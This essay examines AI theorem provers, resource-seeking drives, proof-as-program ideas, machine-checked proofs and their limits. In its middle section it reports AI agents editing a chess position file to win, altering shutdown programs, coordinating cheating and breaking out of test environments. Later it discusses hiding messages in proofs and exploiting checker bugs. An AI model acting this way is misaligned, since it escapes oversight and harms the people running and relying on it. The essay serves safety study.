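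Memory lets a system continue a plan from one proof to the next, but it doesn't create this incentive unless the reward covers many problems. A single problem that takes weeks can have the same effect, because an investment made early can help later in the same problem.

A system that knows how it is trained can predict how people will change it, and can use tactics it already has to protect itself. Training strengthens the steps in successful proofs, so a prover that somehow preferred algebra could keep training from making it a geometer by never finishing a geometry proof. This is like the robot that refuses to learn checkers. A general language model can read about how it is trained, but a prover that has seen only Lean has no obvious way to find out.

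### Could a prover develop wider aims?

The prover in these examples pursues only what its reward describes. Training might instead produce a network that runs its own internal search for something else. AI safety researchers call such a network a mesa-optimiser, and it is the main concern of Hubinger's inner alignment test. For instance, the network might search for ways to empty Lean's list of goals, whereas the developers meant to reward proofs that the kernel accepts. An empty goal list and an accepted proof nearly always occur together, so the rewards would hardly distinguish between them.

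An aim that concerned computers or people would be much more worrying. In his conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky argued that calling a task an intellectual problem doesn't make it safe, because every output of an AI affects the world. A powerful system with bad aims is dangerous if its outputs can start dangerous chains of events, whatever the task is called. This is a fair warning about a prover whose proofs people read or whose code other machines run.

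However, Yudkowsky also told Ngo that an intellectual problem is dangerous when solving it requires thinking about subjects that make dangerous strategies easy to find. He expected the first workable approach to alignment to consist almost entirely of keeping the AI away from such subjects unless it needed them. This is a good argument for restricting an AI to formal mathematics, though he doubted that the restriction would leave it with enough to do.

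An internal search in the prover with three axioms might favour short formulas, but it could hardly favour owning more processors, because it has no way to represent them. Ngo added that humans evolved while struggling to survive, not while solving mathematical problems, and he thought this explained much of their desire for power. Yudkowsky accepted the difference but denied that it was the whole explanation. Proof training contains no comparable struggle, so a purely formal prover probably wouldn't develop the goal of surviving.

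The possibility is more serious for a prover like AlphaProof, which trained on ordinary code before training on proofs. Code refers to processors, files and networks, so such a system might represent them. If it developed an aim that involved them, it could do little to pursue that aim through its tactics, and its developers might not notice the aim until they let the system run commands. Hubinger's worry that a model could build another model would also become more pressing then, because the prover could write and run a learning program.

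Hubinger doubts that tools for inspecting networks would catch a model that was actively trying to evade them. He suggests that it may be easier to verify that a model is myopic, and a myopic model has no reason to deceive anyone for a later benefit. Rewarding each theorem separately encourages myopia, but it doesn't prove that the resulting network is myopic.

### Language models told to win or to finish

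Language model agents often have most of these features. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, told several models to win against a strong chess engine and let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game. Some models edited the file that stored the position instead of trying to outplay the engine. A self-play engine also has the goal of winning, but it has no command for editing files.

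Palisade also asked models to solve simple mathematical problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Some altered the shutdown program and continued with the problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the models they tested stopped interfering once the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority over the task. The models may have misjudged which instruction mattered more. That would be a much milder fault than the one Omohundro described, since his chess robot would resist even the clearest order to shut down.

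A more alarming case involved ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. In August 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated what happened when OpenAI gave agents tasks that were accidentally impossible to solve legitimately. More than 1,200 agents set up an unauthorised message board and coordinated their cheating there. Hundreds broke out of their test environment, and agents attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said that the agents also worked hard to improve their internet access because it might be generally useful to the group. This behaviour is close to what Omohundro meant by a drive, and it appeared in systems that could run code, delegate and reason about the tests they were taking.

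Language models that write proofs have also taken shortcuts, as Gemini did in some of its failed drafts on the Erdős problems. Omohundro's talk distinguishes a robot that aims to win games, which must play chess, from one that aims to increase the number in its record of wins, which can just change the number. A prover's reward is closer to that record, because it depends on what the checking software reports. The prover's easiest way to get an undeserved reward may be to exploit a flawed statement or a bug in the checker, neither of which requires more computers.

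### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis tests

In November 2026, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis without taking over the world's computers. This refutes the idea that any system capable of settling the hypothesis would first try to seize everything it could use. When Claude worked on the zeta function in August, it could run code and delegate to copies of itself, so the result is some evidence that a system of this kind doesn't have a very strong drive to gain resources.

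It is weak evidence about Minsky's case, though. His machine decides that its computers are inadequate, whereas Anthropic gave Claude enough computing power to succeed. Alpöge also guided the work over several months, so Claude was not free to choose any means it liked. And Claude is a general assistant trained for many purposes, while Bostrom's agent cares only about the hypothesis.

A successful prover may gain resources without seeking them. When a company sees that more computing power produces better theorems, it has a reason to buy more. Each new machine increases B, but the company decides whether to buy it and can stop.

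The ExploitGym agents were closer to the conditions in Minsky's story because they couldn't complete their tasks by the permitted means and had other means available. No one knows what Claude would have done if the Riemann hypothesis had needed a thousand times more computing power than Anthropic was willing to provide. The prover with a fixed budget and a short list of tactics would have used up its attempts and stopped.

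## Is a theorem prover also a general-purpose programmer?

A prover with a fixed budget and a short list of tactics cannot run commands on its computer, but the proofs it writes may be programs that someone else can turn into software and run. If practice at proving theorems also teaches a system to write software, the claim about abilities is harder to defend, because software controls so much outside mathematics.

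### How a proof can be a program

In 1934 the logician Haskell Curry noticed that the types of functions look like statements about implication. A function that takes an input of type A and returns an output of type B has the type A → B, which also reads as "A implies B". Whenever such a function exists, the matching statement has a proof, and the reverse holds too. William Howard extended the match to "and" and "or" in a manuscript that he circulated in 1969. Wadler's *Propositions as Types* explains the result, now called the Curry–Howard correspondence:

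| A proof of this | is an object of this kind |
|---|---|
| A and B | a pair, made of a proof of A and a proof of B |
| A or B | a proof of one of them, with a label for which one |
| A implies B | a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B |
| some x has property P | a particular x, with a proof that it has property P |

The short Lean proof that "p and q" implies "q and p" is a procedure of this kind. The same procedure applied to a pair of numbers would turn (3, 7) into (7, 3).

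Howard also saw that running a program corresponds to simplifying a proof. Suppose a proof combines A and B into "A and B", then takes the left half to get A back. Simplifying this proof leaves only the original proof of A. A computer does the same thing when it builds a pair and then reads its first entry.

### A proof that sorts lists

Consider the theorem that every list of numbers has a sorted rearrangement:

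$$\forall l\;\exists m\;\big(\text{Sorted}(m)\wedge\text{Perm}(l,m)\big).$$

Sorted(m) means that no entry in m is larger than the next one, and Perm(l, m) means that every number occurs equally often in l and m. Without the second condition, the empty list would be a correct answer for every l.

The proof is by induction on the length of the list. The empty list is already sorted. For a longer list, set aside the first entry, a, and assume that the rest has a sorted rearrangement. Compare a with the first entry of that rearrangement. If a is no larger, put it in front of that entry. Otherwise compare a with the next entry, and so on. If a is larger than all of them, it goes at the end.

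The proof follows the method programmers call insertion sort. Applied to the list 3, 1, 2, it sets aside 3, then 1, then 2, until the list is empty. It then puts them back in reverse order. Inserting 2 gives the list 2, inserting 1 gives 1, 2, and inserting 3 gives 1, 2, 3.

In the course slides *Insertion Sort*, Frade asks students to complete this proof in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. The finished proof contains instructions for sorting the list and a certificate that the output is correct. An automatic process called extraction discards the certificate and translates the instructions into an ordinary programming language, in this case Haskell, so nobody has to write the sorting program separately.

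Another proof of the same theorem can contain a faster program. If the proof divides the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results, extraction produces merge sort. On a million entries, merge sort needs at most about 20 million comparisons, while insertion sort may need 500 billion. Speed is not part of the theorem, so a prover rewarded only for proving it earns the same reward for either program. A reward for short proofs, like AlphaProof's, might even favour the slower one.

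### Proofs with nothing to extract

Some proofs show that an object exists without identifying it. Computational Complexity's *What Makes a Constructive Proof?* (2023) gives a standard example, the theorem that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Consider √2 raised to the power √2. If the result is rational, the theorem is true, because √2 is irrational. If the result is irrational, raise it to the power √2 again:

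$$\left(\sqrt2^{\sqrt2}\right)^{\sqrt2}=\sqrt2^{\,2}=2.$$

Either way, some pair of irrational numbers works, but the proof does not show which. It relies on the law of excluded middle, under which every statement is either true or false. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a proof of "A or B" must include a label for which one holds. Excluded middle does not provide that label, so an extraction program has no pair to return.

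A much harder argument shows that √2 to the power √2 is irrational, so the second pair is the one that works. Mathematics and Computation's *Constructive gem* (2009) gives an easier example, √2 to the power 2 log₂ 3, which equals 3. The exponent is irrational because if it were a fraction p/q, then 3 to the power 2q, which is odd, would equal 2 to the power p, which is even.

Most mathematicians and much of Lean's library use excluded middle freely, so many AI proofs contain no ordinary program that anyone could extract. About twenty years after Howard's manuscript, Timothy Griffin found that such proofs correspond to programs that can jump back to an earlier step and change their answer. A reader of *Constructive gem* compares this to buying a car with a guarantee. To show that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational, the proof first supplies √2 and √2. If anyone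 shows that √2^√2 is irrational, it supplies √2^√2 and √2 instead.

A theorem prover can still help produce verified software when no program can be extracted from its proofs. A programmer can write the program first and then ask for a proof that it works. Nobody needs to run that proof, so it can use excluded middle. Recent work on AI and verified software mostly takes this approach.

### Plans as by-products of proofs

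A theorem prover can also produce plans. Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, described a program called QA3 that kept track of the objects its proofs constructed. One of his examples involves a robot pushing an object, here a box, and in simplified notation it takes four lines:

```
At(b, s1)
for every s:  At(b, s) → At(c, push(b, c, s))
for every s:  At(c, s) → At(d, push(c, d, s))
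Prove:        there is an s such that At(d, s)
```

Each s is a state of the world. The top line puts the box at place b in the starting state, s1. The next two lines describe what pushing does, where push(b, c, s) is the state that results from pushing the box from b to c in state s. The last line is the theorem that the box can be at d in some state.

QA3 works backwards from the theorem. The box will be at d if the robot pushes it there from c. It will be at c if the robot pushes it there from b, and it starts at b. The state that proves the theorem is therefore

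$$s=\text{push}(c,\,d,\;\text{push}(b,\,c,\;s_1)).$$

Reading this from the inside out gives a plan to push the box from b to c and then from c to d. Green used the same method to solve a puzzle in which a monkey must push a box under some bananas and climb onto it to reach them.

Green also met the difficulty that arises with irrational powers, where a proof can show that a solution exists without identifying it. Suppose action i takes a robot to one of two places, and nobody knows in advance which. From one place, action j leads to the goal, and from the other, action k does. Green's theorem prover, QA3, could prove that the goal was reachable, but its answer was "i then j, or i then k", which does not tell the robot what to do after i. Green added axioms for a test, so that the plan became to do i, check the location, and then choose between j and k.

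QA3 wrote simple programs in the same way, including one that puts two numbers in order. It could not write a list-sorting program in a reasonable time, even when given a function that merges a number into a sorted list. It later succeeded with a different set of axioms.

### Where the world enters

All of QA3's information about boxes came from axioms that people had written, and those axioms also had to cover everything an action leaves unchanged. *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables* (Raphael, 1970) lists this requirement among the main disadvantages of Green's approach, since the prover had to establish all the unchanged facts again after every action. One of Green's axioms stated that pushing an object leaves all other objects where they are, which is false if the object hits another one. Green also expected real objects to slip on an uneven floor. He therefore suggested that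 the robot check the object's position after each push and, if necessary, make a new plan from there.

A prover that accepts any statement can help with software, machines or military campaigns if someone supplies a good enough specification. The specification has to include the knowledge of the world, because the prover only does the reasoning. To plan a bank robbery with a mathematics-only prover, a criminal would have to write accurate axioms about the locks, the guards and the police, and a criminal who could do that would have little need for the prover.

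Software is the important exception. A program's behaviour follows from its code and the rules of its programming language, which are both already exact, so the specification can be very short. For example, someone might ask for a proof that some input makes a given program write outside its allotted memory. The theorem does not refer to people or institutions, and proving it requires no information about what computers are for. But a constructive proof would contain the input, and attackers use such inputs to break into computers.

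An existing program can serve as the specification for a new one. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), AI agents working on 17 software projects translated into Lean produced 92 faster pieces of code, each with a proof that it was equivalent to the code it replaced. These proofs do not require anyone to describe what the software is for.

### Can AI write the specifications?

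New software usually has no older version to match, so someone has to write a specification of what it should do, which can be long. *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) presents 159 programs in Rust, a general-purpose programming language, with specifications that people wrote in Lean. The specifications average 87 lines, about half the programs' average of 171.

*CLEVER* (2025) tests whether AI can write programs and prove them correct. A model reads an English description of a short programming task and writes a specification, which it must prove equivalent to a hidden one written by a person. It must also write a program and prove that it meets the hidden specification. In the original tests, no system completed every step on more than one of the 161 tasks.

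Sosso, Arora and Spitters tested three newer AI agents on the CLEVER benchmark in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), and the best agent completed 59 tasks. Many of the remaining failures came from flaws in the benchmark. They found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 human-written specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. In another 13 tasks, the English description had more than one reasonable interpretation, so an agent could fail by choosing a different one from the human author.

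When the researchers counted every reasonable interpretation as correct, Claude wrote a valid specification for 159 of the 161 tasks over several runs. The agents judged which specifications were valid, though the researchers inspected Claude's results. On tasks where all the benchmark's material was sound, including the human specification and the English description, the best agent completed the whole process up to 96.2% of the time. So for short, well-described functions, AI now seems to write specifications more reliably than the people who built this benchmark did. A specification for a hospital's records system would be much harder, because much of what the hospital needs may not be written down.

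The agents that did this are general models that can read English. If a developer has one of them write specifications for a prover trained only on formal proofs, the combined system has the knowledge of the world that the prover lacks, and no person needs to supply it.

### Do provers trained on mathematics cope with programs?

*VERINA* (Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 189 programming tasks in Lean. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and good specifications for 52.3%, but completed only 4.9% of the proofs.

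*Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, December 2025) reports that Harmonic's prover Aristotle settled 183 of the 189 tasks when given both the code and the specification. It proved 160 of the programs correct and found counterexamples for the other 23. One of those 23 programs was supposed to pick out the most frequent numbers in a list. According to Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code*, the program's specification handled ties badly, and Aristotle exposed the problem with the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4, in which 4 and 1 both occur twice.

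Aristotle includes a language model, so its success does not show that practice at formal mathematics is enough. *Eureka* (2026) compares several types of system on the same benchmark:

| Type of system | VERINA tasks proved |
|---|---|
| General language models | 10.6–19.6% |
| Provers trained for mathematics | 15.9–24.3% |
| A prover trained for verifying code | 68.8% |
| Agents that revise their work using Lean's feedback | 84.7% or more |

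The figures come from different experiments with different budgets, so small gaps mean little. But the provers trained for mathematics did only slightly better than general models, even with 128 attempts at each task. Proofs about programs use the same language and kernel as proofs about numbers, yet skill at one carried over poorly to the other. This counts against Yudkowsky's picture of a prover that gains other abilities with almost no extra training. But the much higher score of the prover trained for code suggests that extra training can provide the missing skill.

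Loops are one likely reason for the difficulty. To prove that a loop works, a prover usually has to find an invariant, a fact that stays true each time the loop repeats. In insertion sort, for example, a useful invariant is that the part of the list already processed is in order. Li and Wang found that in successful proofs by Claude Opus 5.5, the largest tenth of the theorems accounted for 48.5% of all tactics. Judging by their names, most of these theorems dealt with loops, recursion and invariants. A prover trained mainly on contest mathematics would have had much less training on these topics.

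The best general models are improving fast at proving that programs meet their specifications. Claude Opus 5.5 did this for 73.0% of Li and Wang's programs, while the older Claude Opus 4.5 managed 3.8%. The next best agent reached 18.9%. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 89.2% of the smaller programs and 50.0% of the larger ones. Some of the proofs ignore the rounding that computers do with decimal numbers, so they cover an idealised version of the program.

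General models score near the maximum on some other tests. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 proof tasks taken from software repositories, without purpose-built tools. Its score fell to 89 under a stricter rule about which axioms a proof may use.

### From theorem start-ups to software companies

Harmonic's founders believed from the start that an AI with excellent mathematical reasoning would also do well at software engineering. In October 2026 the company extended Aristotle to C software and chip designs, according to KSL's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*. Investors are backing the same idea at &Truth, which is building tools on Lean to check code in many programming languages, according to Kim (2026), *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate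 Formal Software Verification*.

Companies that sell provers have an interest in saying that mathematical skill transfers to software, but their own results give only mixed support. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* reports scores on 100 tasks from real software. The company's prover, Aleph, solved 94% and Aristotle solved 69%, but Google's general model Gemini 3 Pro solved 65%, almost as many as Aristotle.

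Harmonic's most impressive example comes from DIII-D, an American fusion laboratory. According to DIII-D, Aristotle received a single research paper and a prompt of 254 words, and needed four hours to recreate some of the software that controls the laboratory's reactor. That is general-purpose programming. But a prover limited to formal mathematics could not have interpreted the paper or the prompt, so someone else would have had to turn them into a specification first.

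## What does a machine-checked proof guarantee, and what does it leave open?

Once someone has written a specification, an untrusted AI can supply a program and a proof that the program meets the specification, and a kernel can check the proof regardless of what wrote it. A hostile AI could withhold the proof or waste the checker's time, but it cannot get a false theorem accepted if the kernel has no bugs. A business plan from the same AI would be much harder to use safely, because people would have to judge it themselves, and the AI might be better at persuading than they are at judging.

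Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) notes that a proof checker for the Metamath system takes only 300 lines of Python. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof, while the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with that length.

### A world that runs only proven programs

Omohundro predicted that a chess robot would resist being unplugged, but he doesn't think people have to rely on such a machine wanting the right things. He and Tegmark argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. They conclude that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control of very capable AI.

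Tegmark and Omohundro's plan relies on proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a specification. Powerful computer chips would run only such software, and other dangerous equipment would also require proofs. Suppose terrorists want to use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Under this plan, the design software would release only designs with a proof that they are safe for people, the DNA synthesiser would not start without a proof of safety, and the drones would not take off without one.

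Neural networks would help discover the algorithms and find the proofs, but Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the finished systems will generally not be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. People would stay in charge of the specifications, with help from AI. If people can write specifications worth proving, this plan would give a mathematics-only prover the important job that Bob could not find for Alice's one-bit oracle.

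### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, is funding a related idea with £59 million. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system control something like an electricity grid only after a proof that it was safe enough. AI would help experts write a mathematical model of the grid and a definition of harm, then search for a proof that the chance of harm stays below some limit. A formally verified program would check the proof. A proof can cover infinitely many situations. Dalrymple objected that ordinary safety tests cover a finite list of questions, so passing them provides little confidence about a question that isn't on the list.

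Dalrymple also hoped that rival countries might agree to use superhuman AI only with such guarantees, if it could be ready within 15 years and deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI along the way.

The programme has since dropped much of this plan. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that ARIA cancelled a project to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper because general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. The programme's new director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software, and it is due to end in late 2027. *Safeguarded AI* also says that ARIA cancelled the next round of funding for physical systems in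 favour of cybersecurity, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a cybersecurity call that is still open.

None of these changes came from a problem with checking proofs. The programme had assumed that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, and ARIA says that events have proved this wrong. A gatekeeper cannot protect people from an AI if the AI's owner doesn't use the gatekeeper.

### How volunteers checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

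In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. Eight days later, Alpöge released his and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Volunteers answered all four questions for its 17 million lines in about a day, according to the Lean community blog.

Buzzard's list begins with whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean. In this case the statement was older than the proof. It comes from Mathlib, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, report on the project that produced it. In ordinary notation, it is that for every complex number s,

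$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\neq 1\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\;\operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12.$$

The Riemann hypothesis has always excluded the negative even numbers, which are well-known zeros of the zeta function. The Lean statement also excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted this definition.

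The code must also compile. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained identical files of the raw proof. Very large proofs can be difficult to compile. When Buzzard tried to compile Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's last theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, because compiling a Lean file can run programs, and a malicious one could in theory delete his files.

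A proof that compiles might still prove something other than the intended statement, for example if one of its 175,187 files changes a definition. To check for this, the volunteers stated the hypothesis in a separate file using only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the same statement. Maier adds that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and contains no "sorry" placeholders.

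Finally, the proof might exploit a bug in the kernel. Lean's official kernel accepted the proof, and so did several other checkers written in different programming languages. They worked from an exported list of proof steps, which contains no programs to run, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

The certification covers the classical Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's library also contains four theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. As Maier notes, mathematicians often use "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for a claim about much broader families of functions, and these theorems do not settle that claim.

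Other people can already build on the result without understanding it. Volunteers combined it with an existing Lean proof to obtain Robin's inequality, which limits the sum σ(n) of the divisors of a whole number n:

$$\sigma(n) < e^{\gamma}\, n \ln\ln n \quad\text{for } n>5040,$$

where $e^{\gamma}$ is about 1.781. For n = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312, just under the limit of about 39,880.

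A proof posted the same day shows what checking by reading is like. Torres reports that the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, which was written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after the draft appeared, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

### Proving the wrong theorem

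Buzzard gives an example of a bad formal statement, that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This looks like Fermat's last theorem, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is fairly harmless because it makes the statement false, so nobody will prove it.

A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous, because a prover will succeed and people may believe it has solved the real problem. In November 2025, Harmonic's Aristotle took a few hours to prove a version of one of Erdős's problems. That version lacked a key condition, which Erdős had also left out of some of his papers, and without it the problem follows from a known result.

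Misstatements matter most on hard problems. Suppose 5% of a set of 1,000 open problems contain a mistake that makes them easy, and a prover can solve only 2% of the others. The prover will solve about 50 faulty problems and 19 sound ones, so 72% of its apparent successes will be worthless. If it learns from its successes, training will mostly reward it for finding faults in statements, whether or not it intends to cheat. ARIA argues that feedback from a kernel is much harder to game than ordinary software tests, since a proof has to cover every case. That is true of the proof, but the kernel does not protect against a bad statement.

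People also read too much into the existence of Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries.

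Some statements are so long that checking them is a large task. Axiom Math's theorem classifying the finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That reasoning makes sense for a classification, since a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false, but not for safety specifications, where a careless omission usually makes the theorem easier to prove.

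Even a correct formal theorem doesn't show that a written proof of it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations did not correspond to the written one. An AI that must produce working Lean code can change the argument until the code compiles. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop, and no computer can solve it in every case. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis avoids this difficulty with ambiguous prose because Alpöge published no prose version.

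### Bugs in the checkers

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof that Lean's kernel accepted. So did nanoda, an independent checker that exists partly to catch kernel errors. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. The copy of nanoda was a week old, and a newer version had already fixed its bug. Lean's developers had a fix for the kernel an hour after the bug report.

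Paulson (2026), who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compared using an extra checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only for it to break down along with the first. But two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI model specialised in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, had caught all of them.

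If two checkers each miss one random error in 1,000, and their faults are unrelated, both will miss only one error in a million. But an AI trying to get a false proof accepted can look for a bug in each checker and write a proof that exploits both, much as the Collatz proof did. So a second checker may add far less protection against a capable adversary than against an accidental error.

Lean's developers have responded by verifying the checkers themselves. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Claude, supervised by Joachim Breitner, wrote a checker called con-leche and proved that it never accepts a false theorem. A bug in the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause an error, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language. The translation, con-ron, has its own proof that it follows the same method.

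Both checkers accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude had written much of the software that checked its own work, which would be a serious weakness if no other checkers had accepted the proof.

The proof about con-leche also assumes that set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a translation of a close relative of Lean's logic into ordinary set theory with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets. The assumption is a minor worry, because an inconsistency in that theory would cause problems in mathematics well beyond Lean.

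The software around the kernel can mislead people too. *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a nonsensical proof with checkmarks beside it, as if Lean had approved it, although the kernel was not at fault. Lean now has a command that exports a proof and rechecks it with several kernels inside a sandbox.

So far, there is little sign of AI systems attacking proof checkers unprompted. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. But AI has become very good at finding such bugs, so protection should not depend on AI systems choosing not to exploit them.

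### Theorems about a simplified world

Tegmark and Omohundro think it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A program could satisfy this specification and still admit a thief with a stolen password, because the password is valid. A proof that the program satisfies the specification assumes that the computer's hardware behaves as designed, so an intruder who tampers with the hardware could make the program do something the proof rules out.

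A little probability shows how much this matters. Suppose someone proves that, in a mathematical model, the chance of harm is at most ε, and suppose the chance that the model is wrong in some important way is δ. Then in the real world

$$P(\text{harm}) \le (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon + \delta.$$

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, the guarantee is only that the chance of harm is at most about 1%. A better proof that reduced ε to one in a billion would barely change that bound.

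Andrew Dickson made this objection in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety. He argued that proofs are about symbols, but the disasters people most want to prevent involve physical systems too complicated to model precisely or measure completely. Tegmark and Omohundro write that physical and even social systems can be modelled precisely, so much of the disagreement is about how small δ can be. For a terrorist attack that depends on human biology and the behaviour of a whole city, Dickson seems clearly right that nobody can make δ very small soon.

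Safeguarded AI's answer to this problem is more modest. Dalrymple wanted teams of people to audit every model, and he wanted the models to allow for uncertainties nobody can quantify. Ammann adds monitoring software that raises an alarm when what is happening differs from what the model allows. This could detect when a power grid is slowly drifting away from its model, but it would be less useful against a failure that does its damage in the first second. She accepts that as proofs become routine, trust will come to depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

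In pure mathematics δ is zero, because a theorem about prime numbers is not a simplified description of anything else. Machine-checked proofs therefore give their best guarantees in pure mathematics, where a wrong answer would usually do the least harm.

### Proofs that nobody understands

On November 21, hours before the Lean community certified the proof, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no human could reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that no mathematician could be completely certain it was correct. The certification has removed nearly all doubt about correctness, but the objection about understanding remains. Alpöge expects that people will eventually find a much simpler version of the argument.

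The same problem could arise with a safety proof. Suppose an AI proves that a chemical plant's control program will never let the pressure exceed a limit, and engineers later replace a valve. If they understood the proof, they might see at once whether the new valve affects it. Otherwise they would have to ask the AI for another proof and wait. They could still trust each proof the kernel accepted, but they would depend on the AI every time they changed the plant. The association objects to a similar dependence in research, where scientists would rely on machines that AI companies control.

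### How much a proof can tell its readers

Alice's oracle gives people a single bit, and even that is often less informative than it sounds. If mathematicians were 95% sure that the oracle would return a 1, its answer would carry on average only

$$-0.95\log_2 0.95 - 0.05\log_2 0.05 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}$$

of information. A published proof can carry vastly more, because its author can hide a message in choices that make no difference to the check, such as the order of two lines. One such choice in each of the 819,000 theorems and lemmas behind the Riemann hypothesis would leave room for about 17,000 words of English.

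A trusted program could remove many of these choices, for example by renaming lemmas and putting them in a standard order. But it could not easily remove the author's choice between completely different arguments, which can matter much more than any hidden message.

One proof that 91 is not prime is that 7 × 13 = 91. Another uses a theorem of Fermat's, which implies that if 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is actually 64. A kernel would accept either proof, because it checks only whether the theorem follows, but only the first proof reveals the factors. If the number instead had 600 digits and protected someone's messages, a proof that gave its factors would let readers break the encryption, while a proof by remainders would give them no obvious help.

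## Can a purely mathematical result do harm?

A proof that reveals the factors of a 600-digit number could be very valuable to a thief, because some encryption systems make their keys from such factors. Anyone who can break encryption gains power over the things it protects. As Paoletto explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, these include bank logins, private calls, cars and cities' electricity grids.

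### How factors become a key

In public-key encryption, anyone can lock a message with a published key, but only the holder of a private key can unlock it. RSA, a system from 1977, makes both keys from two prime numbers. Real systems use primes of about 300 digits, but textbooks often use 61 and 53. Their product is

$$n = 61 \times 53 = 3233.$$

The owner publishes n, in this case 3233, and an exponent, 17. To send the number 2, someone raises it to the 17th power, which gives 131,072, divides that by 3233 and sends the remainder, 1752. The owner raises 1752 to a private exponent, 2753, divides the result by 3233 and gets a remainder of 2.

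To find the private exponent, the owner subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results, which gives 60 × 52 = 3120. The private exponent is the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 17 and divided by 3120:

$$17 \times 2753 = 46{,}801 = 15 \times 3120 + 1.$$

This works because of a theorem Leonhard Euler proved in the 18th century. If m shares no factor with 3233 other than 1, then m to the power 3120 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3233. Locking and then unlocking a message raises it to the power 46,801, which is 15 × 3120 + 1. The 15 × 3120 part contributes only a factor of 1 to the remainder, so the remainder is the original message.

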